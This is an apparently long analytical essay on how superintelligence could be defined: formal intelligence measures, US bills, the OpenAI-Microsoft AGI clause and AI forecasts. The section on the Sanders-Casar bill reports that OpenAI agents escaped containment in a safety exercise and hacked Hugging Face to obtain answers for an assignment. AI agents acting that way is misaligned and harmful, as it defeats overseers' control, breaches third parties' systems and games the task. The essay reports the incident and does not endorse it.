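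He also shows that if the weights ignore regularity altogether, every agent can get the same score. This happens in a collection of finite environments that never return to an earlier state, when all those of the same size have equal weight. Across such a collection, the past contains no information about the future, so learning is useless. A usable score therefore has to favour environments in which an agent can learn from experience. This is a good reason to prefer some regularity, but it doesn't establish that each additional bit should halve the weight.

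The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. They welcome the idea that intelligence means making good decisions in a wide range of environments. But they find "simplicity" vague, expect people (and perhaps superintelligent machines) to interpret it differently, and know of no serious basis for believing that simple environments are more likely to be real. They observe that the simple and the complex exist together in nature, since elementary particles make up galaxies and organic molecules make up mammals. Machine learning researchers have sound reasons to prefer simple models, but these concern how much computation the models need and how well their predictions carry over to new data, and don't require the world itself to be simple.

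A defender could answer that the weights need not predict what an agent will face. An examiner can give more marks to some questions without claiming that they come up more often in life. Kolmogorov complexity also gives "simple" an exact meaning, though a different one for each machine. The answer seems a fair reply to the complaint about what is real, but it makes the weights a decision about what to reward, which has to be justified.

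The weights in the universal score have to settle every comparison between agents. It would be better to avoid weights entirely, and decision theory offers an uncontroversial first step, which is to discard any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. With three domains, a system that beat human experts in every one was ahead of them whatever the weights. Over all computable environments, however, this step discards no agent. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. If two agents ever act differently, some environment leads both to the point where they diverge, then gives one of them full reward forever and the other nothing.

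### The search for a natural machine

One could reply that nobody would use a rigged machine, and Leike and Hutter themselves call theirs unnatural. Legg and Veness's ranking stayed the same after small changes to the language, but the versions were all variants of one tiny language.

The reply needs a precise definition of "natural". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) mentions Legg and Hutter's suggestion of a machine with as few internal states as possible. This would exclude most rigged machines, but designers can usually reduce the number of states by adding symbols, so which machine is smallest depends on how one measures size. A very simple machine also has its own bias, which Legg and Veness expect to favour small mathematical and logical puzzles like those in IQ tests.

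In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines without anyone having to choose a starting point. He considered a process that jumps repeatedly from one machine to another, with a higher chance of landing on machines that the current one can simulate with a short program. If the share of time spent on each machine stabilized, the most visited machines would be the most natural. But, as Leike and Hutter report, no such stable distribution exists. One could instead accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

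Averaging over all the machines doesn't remove the choice either, because one must still choose how to weight them. Young (2026) studied this for prediction in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, giving every universal machine some weight and combining their priors. He proved that the result is always a prior that some single machine could have produced, and that suitable weights can produce any such prior.

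In Young's setting, data can correct a poor choice. As a predictor sees more sequences from the same source, weight moves to the machines that predicted them well, and the average excess error falls to zero. Data can't correct an intelligence score in this way unless someone decides which source of tasks the score should match. One candidate is the physical world, and choosing it leads to the proposal to restrict the tasks.

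### Agents that do well on any machine

The choice of reference machine may matter only for weak agents. Legg and Veness argue that a very powerful agent such as AIXI will score high on any machine if it can train on sample environments before the test. They expect the machine to matter for more limited agents, though perhaps not enough to rule out a useful test. If they are right, rankings might be most stable among the highly capable agents relevant to superintelligence.

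Training would help with some of the bad cases. An AIXI whose first action led to permanent zero reward could learn from the samples to choose a different one. Training would presumably not help a dogmatic AIXI, which would keep following its policy throughout training as long as the policy kept earning enough reward.

The underlying problem is that AIXI explores too little. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that explores more and, on any machine, eventually does about as well on average as its past actions still allow. This is a weak standard, because an agent can meet it even after permanently ruining its own prospects, as long as it then makes the best of what remains. Such an agent would also be a strange model for superintelligence because, as Leike and Hutter point out, meeting the standard requires excessive exploration, including actions that the agent itself considers likely to be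 extremely harmful or dangerous.

A score that was stable only at the very top of the scale would also not be enough, because a definition of superintelligence has to place systems relative to people. People are limited agents, and the scores of limited agents depend on the choice of machine.

### Restricting the score to human interests

The remaining reply is to choose a machine that resembles the real world. Legg and Veness suggest this for anyone who wants a complex machine. A moderately complex one might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, while the most extreme would simulate reality, with each challenge coming up as often as it does in life. Hibbard more modestly proposes an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, because numbers describe so much of the physical world. Genewein and colleagues offer a version of the same reply when they suggest restricting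 the score to tasks that interest people, as does *Watts-Per-Intelligence* with its finite list.

Basing the score on the real world probably does the most to make high scores mean what people expect. Hibbard notes that agents with built-in knowledge of the Earth do better in the real world than one that starts from nothing, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by a universal agent. Such a score would rank a good self-driving system above that agent at driving, as most people would.

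But it brings human standards back, because how often a challenge comes up depends on whose life one simulates. A bat, a deep-sea fish and a human live in the same physical world but face almost entirely different challenges. Even among people, a farmer in 1500 and a programmer today would supply different lists of challenges. If the list contains what interests people, someone has to decide which people and how much each interest counts, and the universal score was supposed to make those decisions unnecessary.

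Hibbard accepts more openly than most that any definition of intelligence ultimately depends on intuitions people develop by using their minds in the physical world. He writes that a useful measure depends on how its weights "abstract" from that world.

### The score by Carnap's requirements

Of Carnap's four requirements for replacing a vague concept, the score does best on fruitfulness. It gave researchers a precise object to prove theorems about, and the theorems that count against it are among the most informative. But its fruitfulness is narrower than that of Good's definition. Alexander doubts that anyone will prove interesting general laws about the score, such as that a team of more intelligent agents is always more intelligent than a team of less intelligent ones. He thinks laws that hold on every machine would probably be weak, and stronger ones would probably depend on arbitrary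 details.

The score is also simple, since it fits on one line, although that line leaves out the machine and Carnap ranked simplicity last.

The formula for the universal score defines a different score for each reference machine, so two examiners with the same evidence can reach opposite verdicts by choosing different machines. If they agree on a machine, the score has an exact value, but they still can't compute it.

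How closely the universal score matches what people mean by superintelligence also depends on the reference machine used to define it. With the small programming language that Legg and Veness used, better learning programs scored higher, as they should. With some other machines, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum, which is as clear a failure as classing a pocket calculator as superintelligent. A machine modelled on human life would give the closest match, but only because its designers had already decided which abilities matter.

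## Other formal measures that do not start from humans

Several researchers have proposed measures of intelligence that don't use humans as the yardstick or rely on Legg and Hutter's weighted sum over all environments. These measures avoid some of the problems with choosing a reference machine, but each involves a different choice instead.

### Optimization power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring a mind by how small a target it hits:

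1. Rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences.
2. Find the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved.
3. Convert that share into bits by taking log₂(1 / share), so that halving the share adds one bit.

Ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings. If a machine picks the setting it ranks fourth, then 4 of the 1,024 are at least as good. That is one in 256, or 8 bits of optimization power.

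This calculation treats every setting as equally likely when no agent is at work. If the switches instead tend to spring back by themselves and land on one of the best four settings a quarter of the time, the same choice is worth only 2 bits. Yudkowsky points out that people tend to judge solutions against their own baseline. They give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would hardly ever find it. He thinks this is one reason people say machines still aren't intelligent.

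An examiner could deliberately use humans as the baseline and score a result by how rarely people match it. But the measure would then be a rank among people, like IQ. A result that one person in eight billion could match would score about 33 bits, so a score of 50 bits would be another rank that nobody holds.

The number of bits also depends on how the outcomes are listed. If a chess game has three equally likely outcomes (win, draw and loss), winning is worth about 1.6 bits, but listing every possible final position would give a different number. The switches can never yield more than 10 bits, however capable the machine is. One commenter on the essay complained that the number seems to depend mainly on the size of the problem and does not account for how many attempts the agent made. The second complaint is serious, because a program that tries 1,000 settings at random and keeps the best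 has a 98% chance of reaching 8 bits or more.

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as bits in a single domain. This definition again raises the question of which domains count, and adds the question of how to measure efficiency. Richard Kennaway suggested bits per second in a comment on a repost by MinibearRex (2012), but then noted that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent.

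*Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) instead measures the resources a search uses. Its measure, designed for living things such as amoebas, divides the resources a random search would use by those the organism uses, then takes the base-10 logarithm. Random guessing takes 256 attempts on average to find one of the best four switch settings. If every attempt uses the same resources, an agent that needs two attempts scores log₁₀(128), or about 2.1. This fixes the problem of repeated attempts, but somebody still had to choose random search as the baseline.

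Another commenter asked what separates optimization power from wealth, since rich people also achieve unlikely goals. The formula alone doesn't separate them.

The measure also does not show what an agent wants. Suppose 30 coin flips produce an ordinary-looking sequence. A mind that wanted exactly that sequence exerted 30 bits of optimization power, but if nobody wanted it, there was no optimization. Yudkowsky proposes crediting a mind with a goal only when doing so shortens the whole description of what happened, and a goal that merely lists the 30 results does not shorten it.

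### Goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, has developed this idea furthest. She compares policies (complete rules for choosing actions) where Yudkowsky compares outcomes. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, define an agent's intelligence as

g = −log Pr[ L(π) ≤ L(π*) ]

where π* is the agent's own policy, π is a policy drawn at random from some baseline, and L is the expected loss, which is lower the better a policy serves the agent's goal. If one random policy in 256 does at least as well as the agent, the score is 8 bits, taking logarithms to base 2.

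Someone has to choose the baseline, and one that treats every sequence of decisions as equally likely can give a machine a high score just for doing what it does. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and its program is 1,000 bits long. Under this baseline, the chance of matching all its decisions is 2^(−10,000). One could credit the machine with the goal "do exactly what this machine does", which takes only about 1,000 bits to describe, so the machine would score about 9,000 bits. Readers discussing *PreDCA*, an explanation of a safety proposal that uses Kosoy's formula, raised this problem for a human brain. Their solution, which Kosoy and Appel also favour, is a baseline that makes simple policies more probable. The machine's own program then has a probability of about 2^(−1,000), which removes the 9,000-bit advantage.

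Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, builds the cost of describing the goal into the measure:

g(π) = the highest value, over all U and M, of K(π′) − K(U, M)

Here U is a goal one might attribute to the agent, and M is a reference machine that fixes what the agent initially expects of the world. π′ is the simplest policy that serves U at least as well as π does, given those expectations, and K is length in bits, as before. If matching an agent's results takes a program of at least 500 bits, and describing its goal and expectations takes 120, the agent scores at least 380. A thermostat scores close to zero because a very simple policy does as well. It does pursue a goal reliably, but that is a separate property, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a measure for that alone. Kosoy also considers a version with the negative logarithm, and whether the two versions always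 agree to within a constant is an open problem.

Changing the reference machine affects this measure much less than it affects the universal score. By the invariance theorem, a different machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, and here those bits are added or subtracted instead of serving as exponents. If two agents' scores can each shift by up to 1,000 bits, an agent that leads by more than 2,000 bits on one machine also leads on the other. Kosoy also criticizes the universal score for assuming that the goal arrives as a reward signal. Her own measure uses the goal that best explains the agent's behaviour.

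Its main weakness is that an agent's score can't be much higher than the length of its program, and powerful programs can be short. A program that searches every line of play to the end of the game would fit on a few pages and play perfect chess, although no computer could ever finish the search. Because this program would do at least as well as any other with the same goal, none of them, including Stockfish, can score much higher than its length. When a reader raised a general version of this objection, Kosoy replied that she knew of it and regards the present formula as a toy model, and that a realistic version would have to count computing time as well as length.

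It is also unclear how the 2021 version could describe humans. In that framework an agent is part of the physical universe, and the mathematics requires that no outcome be worse than the destruction of everything. People can easily imagine worse outcomes, and when a reader asked how the framework could describe humans, Kosoy answered that she didn't know. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still offered only speculative explanations for this requirement, but Kosoy later added a note that there was now a "seemingly satisfactory solution".

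### Efficiency at acquiring skills

Chess knowledge counts for little in the definition that the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019, because he measures how well a system learns. Goldfeder and colleagues quote his definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, given the system's built-in knowledge ("priors"), its experience, and how far it has to generalize. In outline, the score on each task is

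generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the overall score is an average over the tasks. Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a puzzle whose generalization difficulty is 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs experience worth 0.1 and scores 2. The second needs experience worth 1.0 and scores 0.5. Deep Blue would score almost nothing, since its programmers supplied nearly everything it needed for chess.

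The formula doesn't mention people, but whoever applies it has to choose the tasks, the level of skill required and what counts as built-in knowledge. Chollet wanted to compare machines with people fairly, so he proposed tests that assume only what psychologists think humans are born with or learn very early, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small collections can be counted. He based the first ARC puzzles, the forerunners of ARC-AGI-3, on this human knowledge, and puzzles based on a bat's innate knowledge would be quite different.

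Goldfeder and colleagues object that Chollet himself calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense, which they consider a contradiction in terms. They object more to the word "general" than to the measure. They agree with him that learning matters more than existing skill, and their own concept of "superhuman adaptable intelligence" also relies on speed of learning.

The measure fits superintelligence less well. A machine that outdid every scientist alive could score lower than a bright child if it had needed all the text ever written and a thousand years of simulated practice to get there. People who hope for or fear superintelligence are mostly thinking of what it could do, even if such a machine might be called very capable without being very intelligent. The two quantities in the denominator are also hard to measure. Nobody knows how many bits of knowledge a newborn has, so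 nobody can calculate the human score that a superintelligence would have to exceed.

### Letting environments vote

Alexander compares the intelligence of two agents without giving either a numerical score. He treats each environment as a voter that votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie.

Simple majorities won't do, because they can go in circles:

| Environment | Best | Second | Worst |
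|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B in two of the three environments, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. Arrow's theorem, a result about elections, shows that this difficulty is general. With finitely many voters, any method lets one voter decide the whole outcome if it meets two modest conditions: a unanimous preference wins, and the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two. Alexander had already shown that a single environment is a poor measure of intelligence.

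With infinitely many voters there are other methods, which use a device called an ultrafilter. An ultrafilter sorts every possible set of environments into winning and losing coalitions by four rules:

- The empty set loses.
- A winning coalition still wins if more environments join it.
- The overlap of two winning coalitions wins.
- For any set of environments, either that set wins or all the remaining environments do.

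Agent A is more intelligent than B if the environments in which A earns more form a winning coalition. The third rule prevents circular rankings. If A earns more than B throughout one winning coalition and B earns more than C throughout another, then A earns more than C in all the environments the two coalitions share, which also form a winning coalition. Any two agents can be compared, and adding a new agent never changes the order of the others.

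The difficulty is choosing an ultrafilter. If the environments are numbered, and A earns more in all the even-numbered ones and B in all the odd-numbered ones, one of these sets must win, but nothing about the agents determines which. Mathematicians can prove that ultrafilters without a dictator exist, but also that nobody can exhibit one. In any such ultrafilter, every finite coalition loses. A could therefore beat B in the first trillion environments without affecting the verdict, so no amount of testing could settle which agent is ahead.

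Alexander wanted to compare agents in a way that let him prove general laws. One of the laws he proved fits poorly with the usual definition of superintelligence, which values breadth. Suppose an agent acts like the best mathematician whenever its first observation is an equation, and otherwise acts like the best lawyer. Under any ultrafilter, this agent is exactly as intelligent as one of the two, so combining specialists in this way never yields anything more intelligent than the better of them.

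The size of a win doesn't matter either. Earning 10,000 more units of reward counts the same as earning 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by arguing that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by a positive number doesn't really change the task. He also considers his method unsuitable for humans, because it treats agents as fixed, whereas people carry what they learn from one environment into the next.

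### Software and the machine that runs it

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett has a more basic objection to theories such as AIXI. What a program does depends on the hardware that interprets it, so the same string of bits might play chess on one computer and crash another. Bennett therefore argues that claims about how a software superintelligence would behave are not objective unless they take the interpreter into account. He calls the mistake of ignoring the interpreter "computational dualism", after the view that the mind is a separate substance from the body. The universal score, for example, depends on its reference machine.

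In a related objection, Kosoy and Appel doubt that the line between an agent and its environment is a well-defined property of the physical universe. They too try to describe the agent as part of the world.

Bennett's alternative describes a system, including its body, by what it does within its environment, and defines intelligence as the ability to generalize from past cases to new ones. Many policies usually fit the same past cases. AIXI favours the simplest explanations, while Bennett prefers the "weakest" policy, the one that rules out the least while still fitting everything seen so far. He proves that this choice gives the best chance of generalizing if all tasks are equally likely. His upper bound on intelligent behaviour is what a system would achieve if it always chose the weakest policy and had the body best suited to the task. He concludes that AGI will be safer and more limited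 than some theorists expect.

The argument is good against claims about a program in the abstract, but weaker against ordinary tests, in which examiners run a model on particular hardware and judge the two together. The bound also depends on a choice, because treating all tasks as equally likely is itself a prior.

### What each measure needs, and whether it could set a threshold

| Proposal | What someone has to choose | What it yields |
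|---|---|---|
| Optimization power | The outcomes, the agent's preferences and a baseline | Bits |
| Kosoy and Appel, 2021 | The baseline policies, a prior and the goal | Bits |
| Kosoy, 2023 | A reference machine, which matters only up to a constant | Bits |
| Chollet, 2019 | The tasks, the skill required and what counts as built in | A ratio |
| Alexander, 2019 | The environments and an ultrafilter | An order, without distances |
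| Bennett | How likely each task is | An upper bound |

None of these proposals sets a threshold for superintelligence. Alexander's measure could not set one at "far above human ability", because it does not give the distance between two agents. Bennett's bound is a maximum, like AIXI's score, so a threshold would have to be lower.

A threshold on Chollet's scale could be a multiple of human efficiency, such as ten times, but it would identify an exceptional learner. Kosoy's 2023 measure is the most promising in principle because it requires the fewest choices and no computable agent reaches a maximum, so a score above the human one is always possible. But nobody can calculate the human score, and the formula needed for realistic agents does not exist yet.

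Optimization power is the easiest to apply to a single task. One could require a machine to beat the best human result by 20 bits, meaning that only about one in a million of the outcomes at least as good as the human's is also as good as the machine's. The total number of outcomes cancels out of this comparison, but the relative likelihood of the good ones still matters. Yudkowsky warns that exact values cannot be obtained for the vast majority of real problems.

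Even when someone can count the possible solutions, a lead of 20 bits may make little practical difference. Suppose the best human planner finds a delivery route of 100 kilometres and a machine finds one of 99.5. If only one in a million of the routes no longer than 100 kilometres is 99.5 kilometres or less, the machine leads by 20 bits with a route that is only half a kilometre shorter.

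## Definitions in laws, contracts and forecasts

Formal measures do not yet supply a usable threshold for superintelligence, but legislators, companies and forecasters need one. Some describe it in words, while others choose a number that someone can check, leave the decision to a panel, or declare what the word covers. All of these methods misclassify some systems, and how much that matters depends on the definition's purpose. False alarms can be acceptable in a definition meant to trigger protective action early, as Aguilera Briones observes, but not in one that settles a public dispute.

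### A petition and two bills

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 petition calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. In March 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted that demand in a draft bill on data centres. The petition describes superintelligence as superior to humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so its ban would not cover a machine that was superhuman at hacking, persuasion and strategy but poor at mathematics and science. Many of the signatories would presumably want to ban such a machine too. This gap is tolerable in a petition, because nobody can be punished for violating one.

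A statute needs more care. In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, under which an AI is a superintelligence if it has all of the following characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
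- It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It has the potential to modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

"Match" requires only parity with humans, whereas almost every other definition requires a margin over them. "Human" could mean a typical adult, and "most" could mean 51%. An autonomous program that equalled the median adult at 60% of tasks and could rewrite its own code would therefore qualify, though many researchers would hesitate to call it even an AGI. A machine that outclassed every living scientist but could not alter itself would not qualify. The wording about easy modification might let it in, because a developer could perhaps give it access to its own code, but that depends on what counts as easy.

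These mistakes would have little effect, because the bill would create a testing programme, not ban superintelligence. The programme, in the Department of Energy, would help Congress judge whether AI systems might become superintelligent and would propose responses, which could include nationalization. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to a committee.

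Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. They changed their definition between announcing the bill and introducing it. The table compares the definition in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released on 3 September 2026, with the one from the bill's introduction on 23 September, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

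| | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level | matches or exceeds human performance | exceeds human performance |
| Breadth | a broad range of domains or tasks | most domains |
| Or, instead, the power to | disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

The earlier wording could have covered AI that was already on sale. GPT-6 Astra solves extremely hard mathematics problems and learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person, so a prosecutor could have argued that its strengths amounted to "a broad range". That argument is harder to make about "most domains", because there is still much ordinary paid work that the leading models can't do. Press reports shortened the definition further. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders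 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would prohibit any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or could disempower humanity. The quoted phrase doesn't mention domains, so it might cover even a chess program.

The alternative test, the ability to disempower humanity, doesn't require broad abilities. A program that could design a pandemic virus and run an automated laboratory to make it might count as a superintelligence even if it could do nothing else. The sponsors would still want such a program banned, so the flaw is more in the use of the word than in the policy. Enforcement is a bigger problem, because no examiner can safely let a system try to disempower humanity.

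Sanders's announcement also cited an incident described in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers they needed for an assignment. The agents were plainly dangerous, but it is far from clear that they met either test. The bill would cover such systems through a separate pause on advanced AI. Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) adds that the sponsors treat a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal make a similar ability part of the definition.

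A vague definition is a serious problem when violations carry prison sentences, because developers need to know before they train a model whether it will be legal. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to determine when improvements across a sufficiently broad range of abilities become unacceptable. They won't have to do so soon, because the bill is still in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January.

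### Counting operations

Both bills base their more immediate rules on the amount of computation used in training. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing duties apply to developers of any system whose training took more than 10^26 operations, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Stan reports that Sanders and Casar's pause covers systems that took 10^25 or more. A developer can estimate this figure before training begins, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and how long they ran. That would be a considerable advantage in the kind of treaty Sanders and Casar want the United States to pursue, because governments that distrust each other are unlikely to accept each other's judgments of a machine's intelligence.

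A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would therefore need

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is roughly the size of the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024. Such a model is "advanced" according to Sanders and Casar but not according to Hawley and Blumenthal, and nobody thinks it is superintelligent. A treaty that defined superintelligence by either number would eventually cover many mediocre models.

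The computing threshold could also miss a real superintelligence. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take less than 10^25 in three and a half years. A developer could also train a modest model and then run it for a very long time, or run a million copies. Hawley and Blumenthal define "computing power" to include what it takes to run a model, but their threshold counts only the power used in training.

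They anticipated that the number would go out of date, so they let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced system, which would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Requiring approval prevents an official from quietly weakening the rule, but it also makes the rule slow to change, and the number may need revising as often as the old export limits on computers did.

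### The $100 billion test

In 2019 OpenAI licensed its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft, so the two companies eventually needed to define AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by the news site The Information about their undisclosed 2023 agreement. According to the report, the agreement said OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

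The words "only when" make the profit a necessary condition for AGI, although people often describe it as the whole definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that the agreement also required systems to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. Profit by itself would be a poor test of intelligence, since Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. Added to the performance requirement, the profit requirement can only exclude systems that would otherwise qualify, such as a superintelligence that competition had forced its owner to sell at cost.

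The condition is also less objective than it looks, because it concerns the "ability" to generate profits. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect a profitable year before 2029. Declaring AGI sooner would therefore have required a forecast of future earnings, and the two companies could easily have disagreed about it.

METR's *AGI*, a short guide to definitions, mentions a different economic test, growth of 10% a year in the world economy. Like the profit test, it would miss a superintelligence that its developer used only for internal research. Aguilera Briones objects more generally that economic value is not a cognitive property. A machine can replace a worker because it is cheap, and it can match human thinking in areas where nobody is hiring.

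### An expert panel, for six months

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced an agreement with OpenAI under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and the companies' revenue-sharing agreement. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give the definition they would apply.

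A panel can weigh evidence that no formula covers, and an outside panel is less likely to have a stake in the decision. But this panel had no role until OpenAI declared AGI, so it could stop a premature claim but could do nothing if OpenAI built AGI without declaring it, or if another company built it. The panel might also have approved a system that answered every question its members thought to ask but could not keep a project going for a month.

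The agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI itself. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before any declaration of AGI, its models would be subject to computing-power thresholds, whose values the companies did not disclose. A panel's verdict on a finished system would not have worked here, because the restriction had to apply to models still under development.

In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, which Willison quotes, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap.

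Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. That is probably right about the money, but it is an inference, since the new announcement does not mention the panel or the rights to research methods. Aguilera Briones notes that the public documents do not explain why the companies changed the terms or whether the panel still has a function. The companies replaced conditions that depended on recognizing AGI with dates and a sum of money, which are much easier to verify.

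### "Super Intelligence" by order

In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026, President Trump complained that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and said that American government documents would use "super intelligence" instead. An executive order followed a week later. Business Today reports that the administration has yet to define the new term, but also that the term supersedes the statutory definition of artificial intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order tells agencies to use the new name but leaves the legal definition unchanged. Arnold & Porter's reading is more plausible, since a president cannot amend a statute by executive order.

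Read as a definition of superintelligence, the order includes every spam filter. It covers every superintelligent machine, since all of them would be AI, but it would exclude a superintelligence that was not artificial, such as a group of people with greatly enhanced brains. Applying it requires no testing, because the order changes a name and does not distinguish between more and less capable systems.

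The change still causes problems. At the United Nations, Trump said "We will only encourage superintelligence", and the next day Sanders and Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. They disagree about policy, since Trump also rejects a pause on advanced AI, but the word makes them sound further apart than they are. A supporter of the bill could welcome most of what the order calls super intelligence, including AI for healthcare. The bill defines its own term, so the renaming should not affect it. A law that used the word without defining it would be more vulnerable, because the word's ordinary meaning could shift if official documents use it for all AI.

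### How wording moves forecasts

Forecasts can depend heavily on how the milestone is described. In a 2023 survey, some AI researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median estimate, which Aguilera Briones cites, was a 10% chance by 2027 and an even chance by 2047. Other researchers estimated when labour would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their median estimate was an even chance by 2116.

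The researchers expected full automation of labour 69 years after the milestone about tasks, but it should come no later than that milestone. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. Perhaps the word "occupation" made the researchers picture all of a surgeon's or teacher's work, and "task" something smaller. These dates now matter mainly as history, because AI has advanced so far since 2023, but the gap between them is a reason to be careful when comparing any two forecasts with different wording.

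The 2026 forecasts differ in wording and in many other ways. The Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The AI Futures Project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November.

| Who answered | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Median 2047 |
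| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | Median 2116 |
| The institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, assuming it happens this century |
| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, on the same assumption |
| The AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

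The AI Futures Project compares AI with top experts rather than people at the 90th percentile, which should make its forecast date later, but it also allows exceptions, which should make the date earlier. A machine that outperformed top experts in all but two or three professions might satisfy "virtually all" but not "every". Unless forecasters expect AI to take another two decades to surpass experts in those last few professions, wording can't account for most of the gap between the dates.

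The choice of respondents probably explains more of the difference. The institute polled a panel of outsiders, while the AI Futures Project's figures come from a small team that has studied rapid AI progress for years and published a scenario about it. The team also answered about half a year later, after sharply shortening its own forecasts. Separating these influences would require asking both groups both questions in the same month. Neither milestone quite meets the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence, which also requires a margin over the best humans.

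Forecasters can at least keep the human side of the comparison fixed. Aguilera Briones describes a threshold common in forecasting and risk work, the automation of more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, judged by what machines could do rather than what employers have adopted. Without the date, the milestone might never be reached, because people whose jobs disappear take up new ones that machines can't yet do. But machines can also automate much of a fixed list without being intelligent. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms, and today fewer than 2% do, so tractors and other ordinary machines would have covered much of the distance to 90% on a list of jobs from 1800.

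The threshold fixes the jobs but not how well people do them. A question that also fixed the people might read:

*Before 1 January 2036, will one AI system be able to do at least 90% of the jobs on a published list from 2025, each better and more cheaply than the best tenth of the people who held that job in 2025, with the tools they had then?*

To settle this in 2036, judges would need samples of work from 2025 with records of its cost. They would also have to assess jobs that employers had never given to a machine.

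### Who writes, certifies and revises

Aguilera Briones proposes examining who controls a definition as well as what it contains. He rates a definition low, partial or high on five criteria: whether people can test it, whether it requires breadth, whether it is explicit about autonomy, how precisely it specifies the comparison, and whether its meaning stays stable over time. He does not combine the scores, because a total would hide the disagreements. A separate, unscored audit records who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. He does not assume that anyone who benefits from a definition acted in bad faith.

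Three of his audit's questions bring out differences among the definitions in this section:

| Definition | Who wrote it | Who decides that a system meets it | Who can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's superintelligence | Two senators | Nobody in particular | Congress |
| Their limit of 10^26 operations | The same senators | Anyone with reliable records of the training | The Secretary of Energy, with the approval of Congress |
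| AGI in the 2025 contract | Two companies | OpenAI, then the panel | The same two companies |
| "Super Intelligence" | The president | Nobody needs to | The president |

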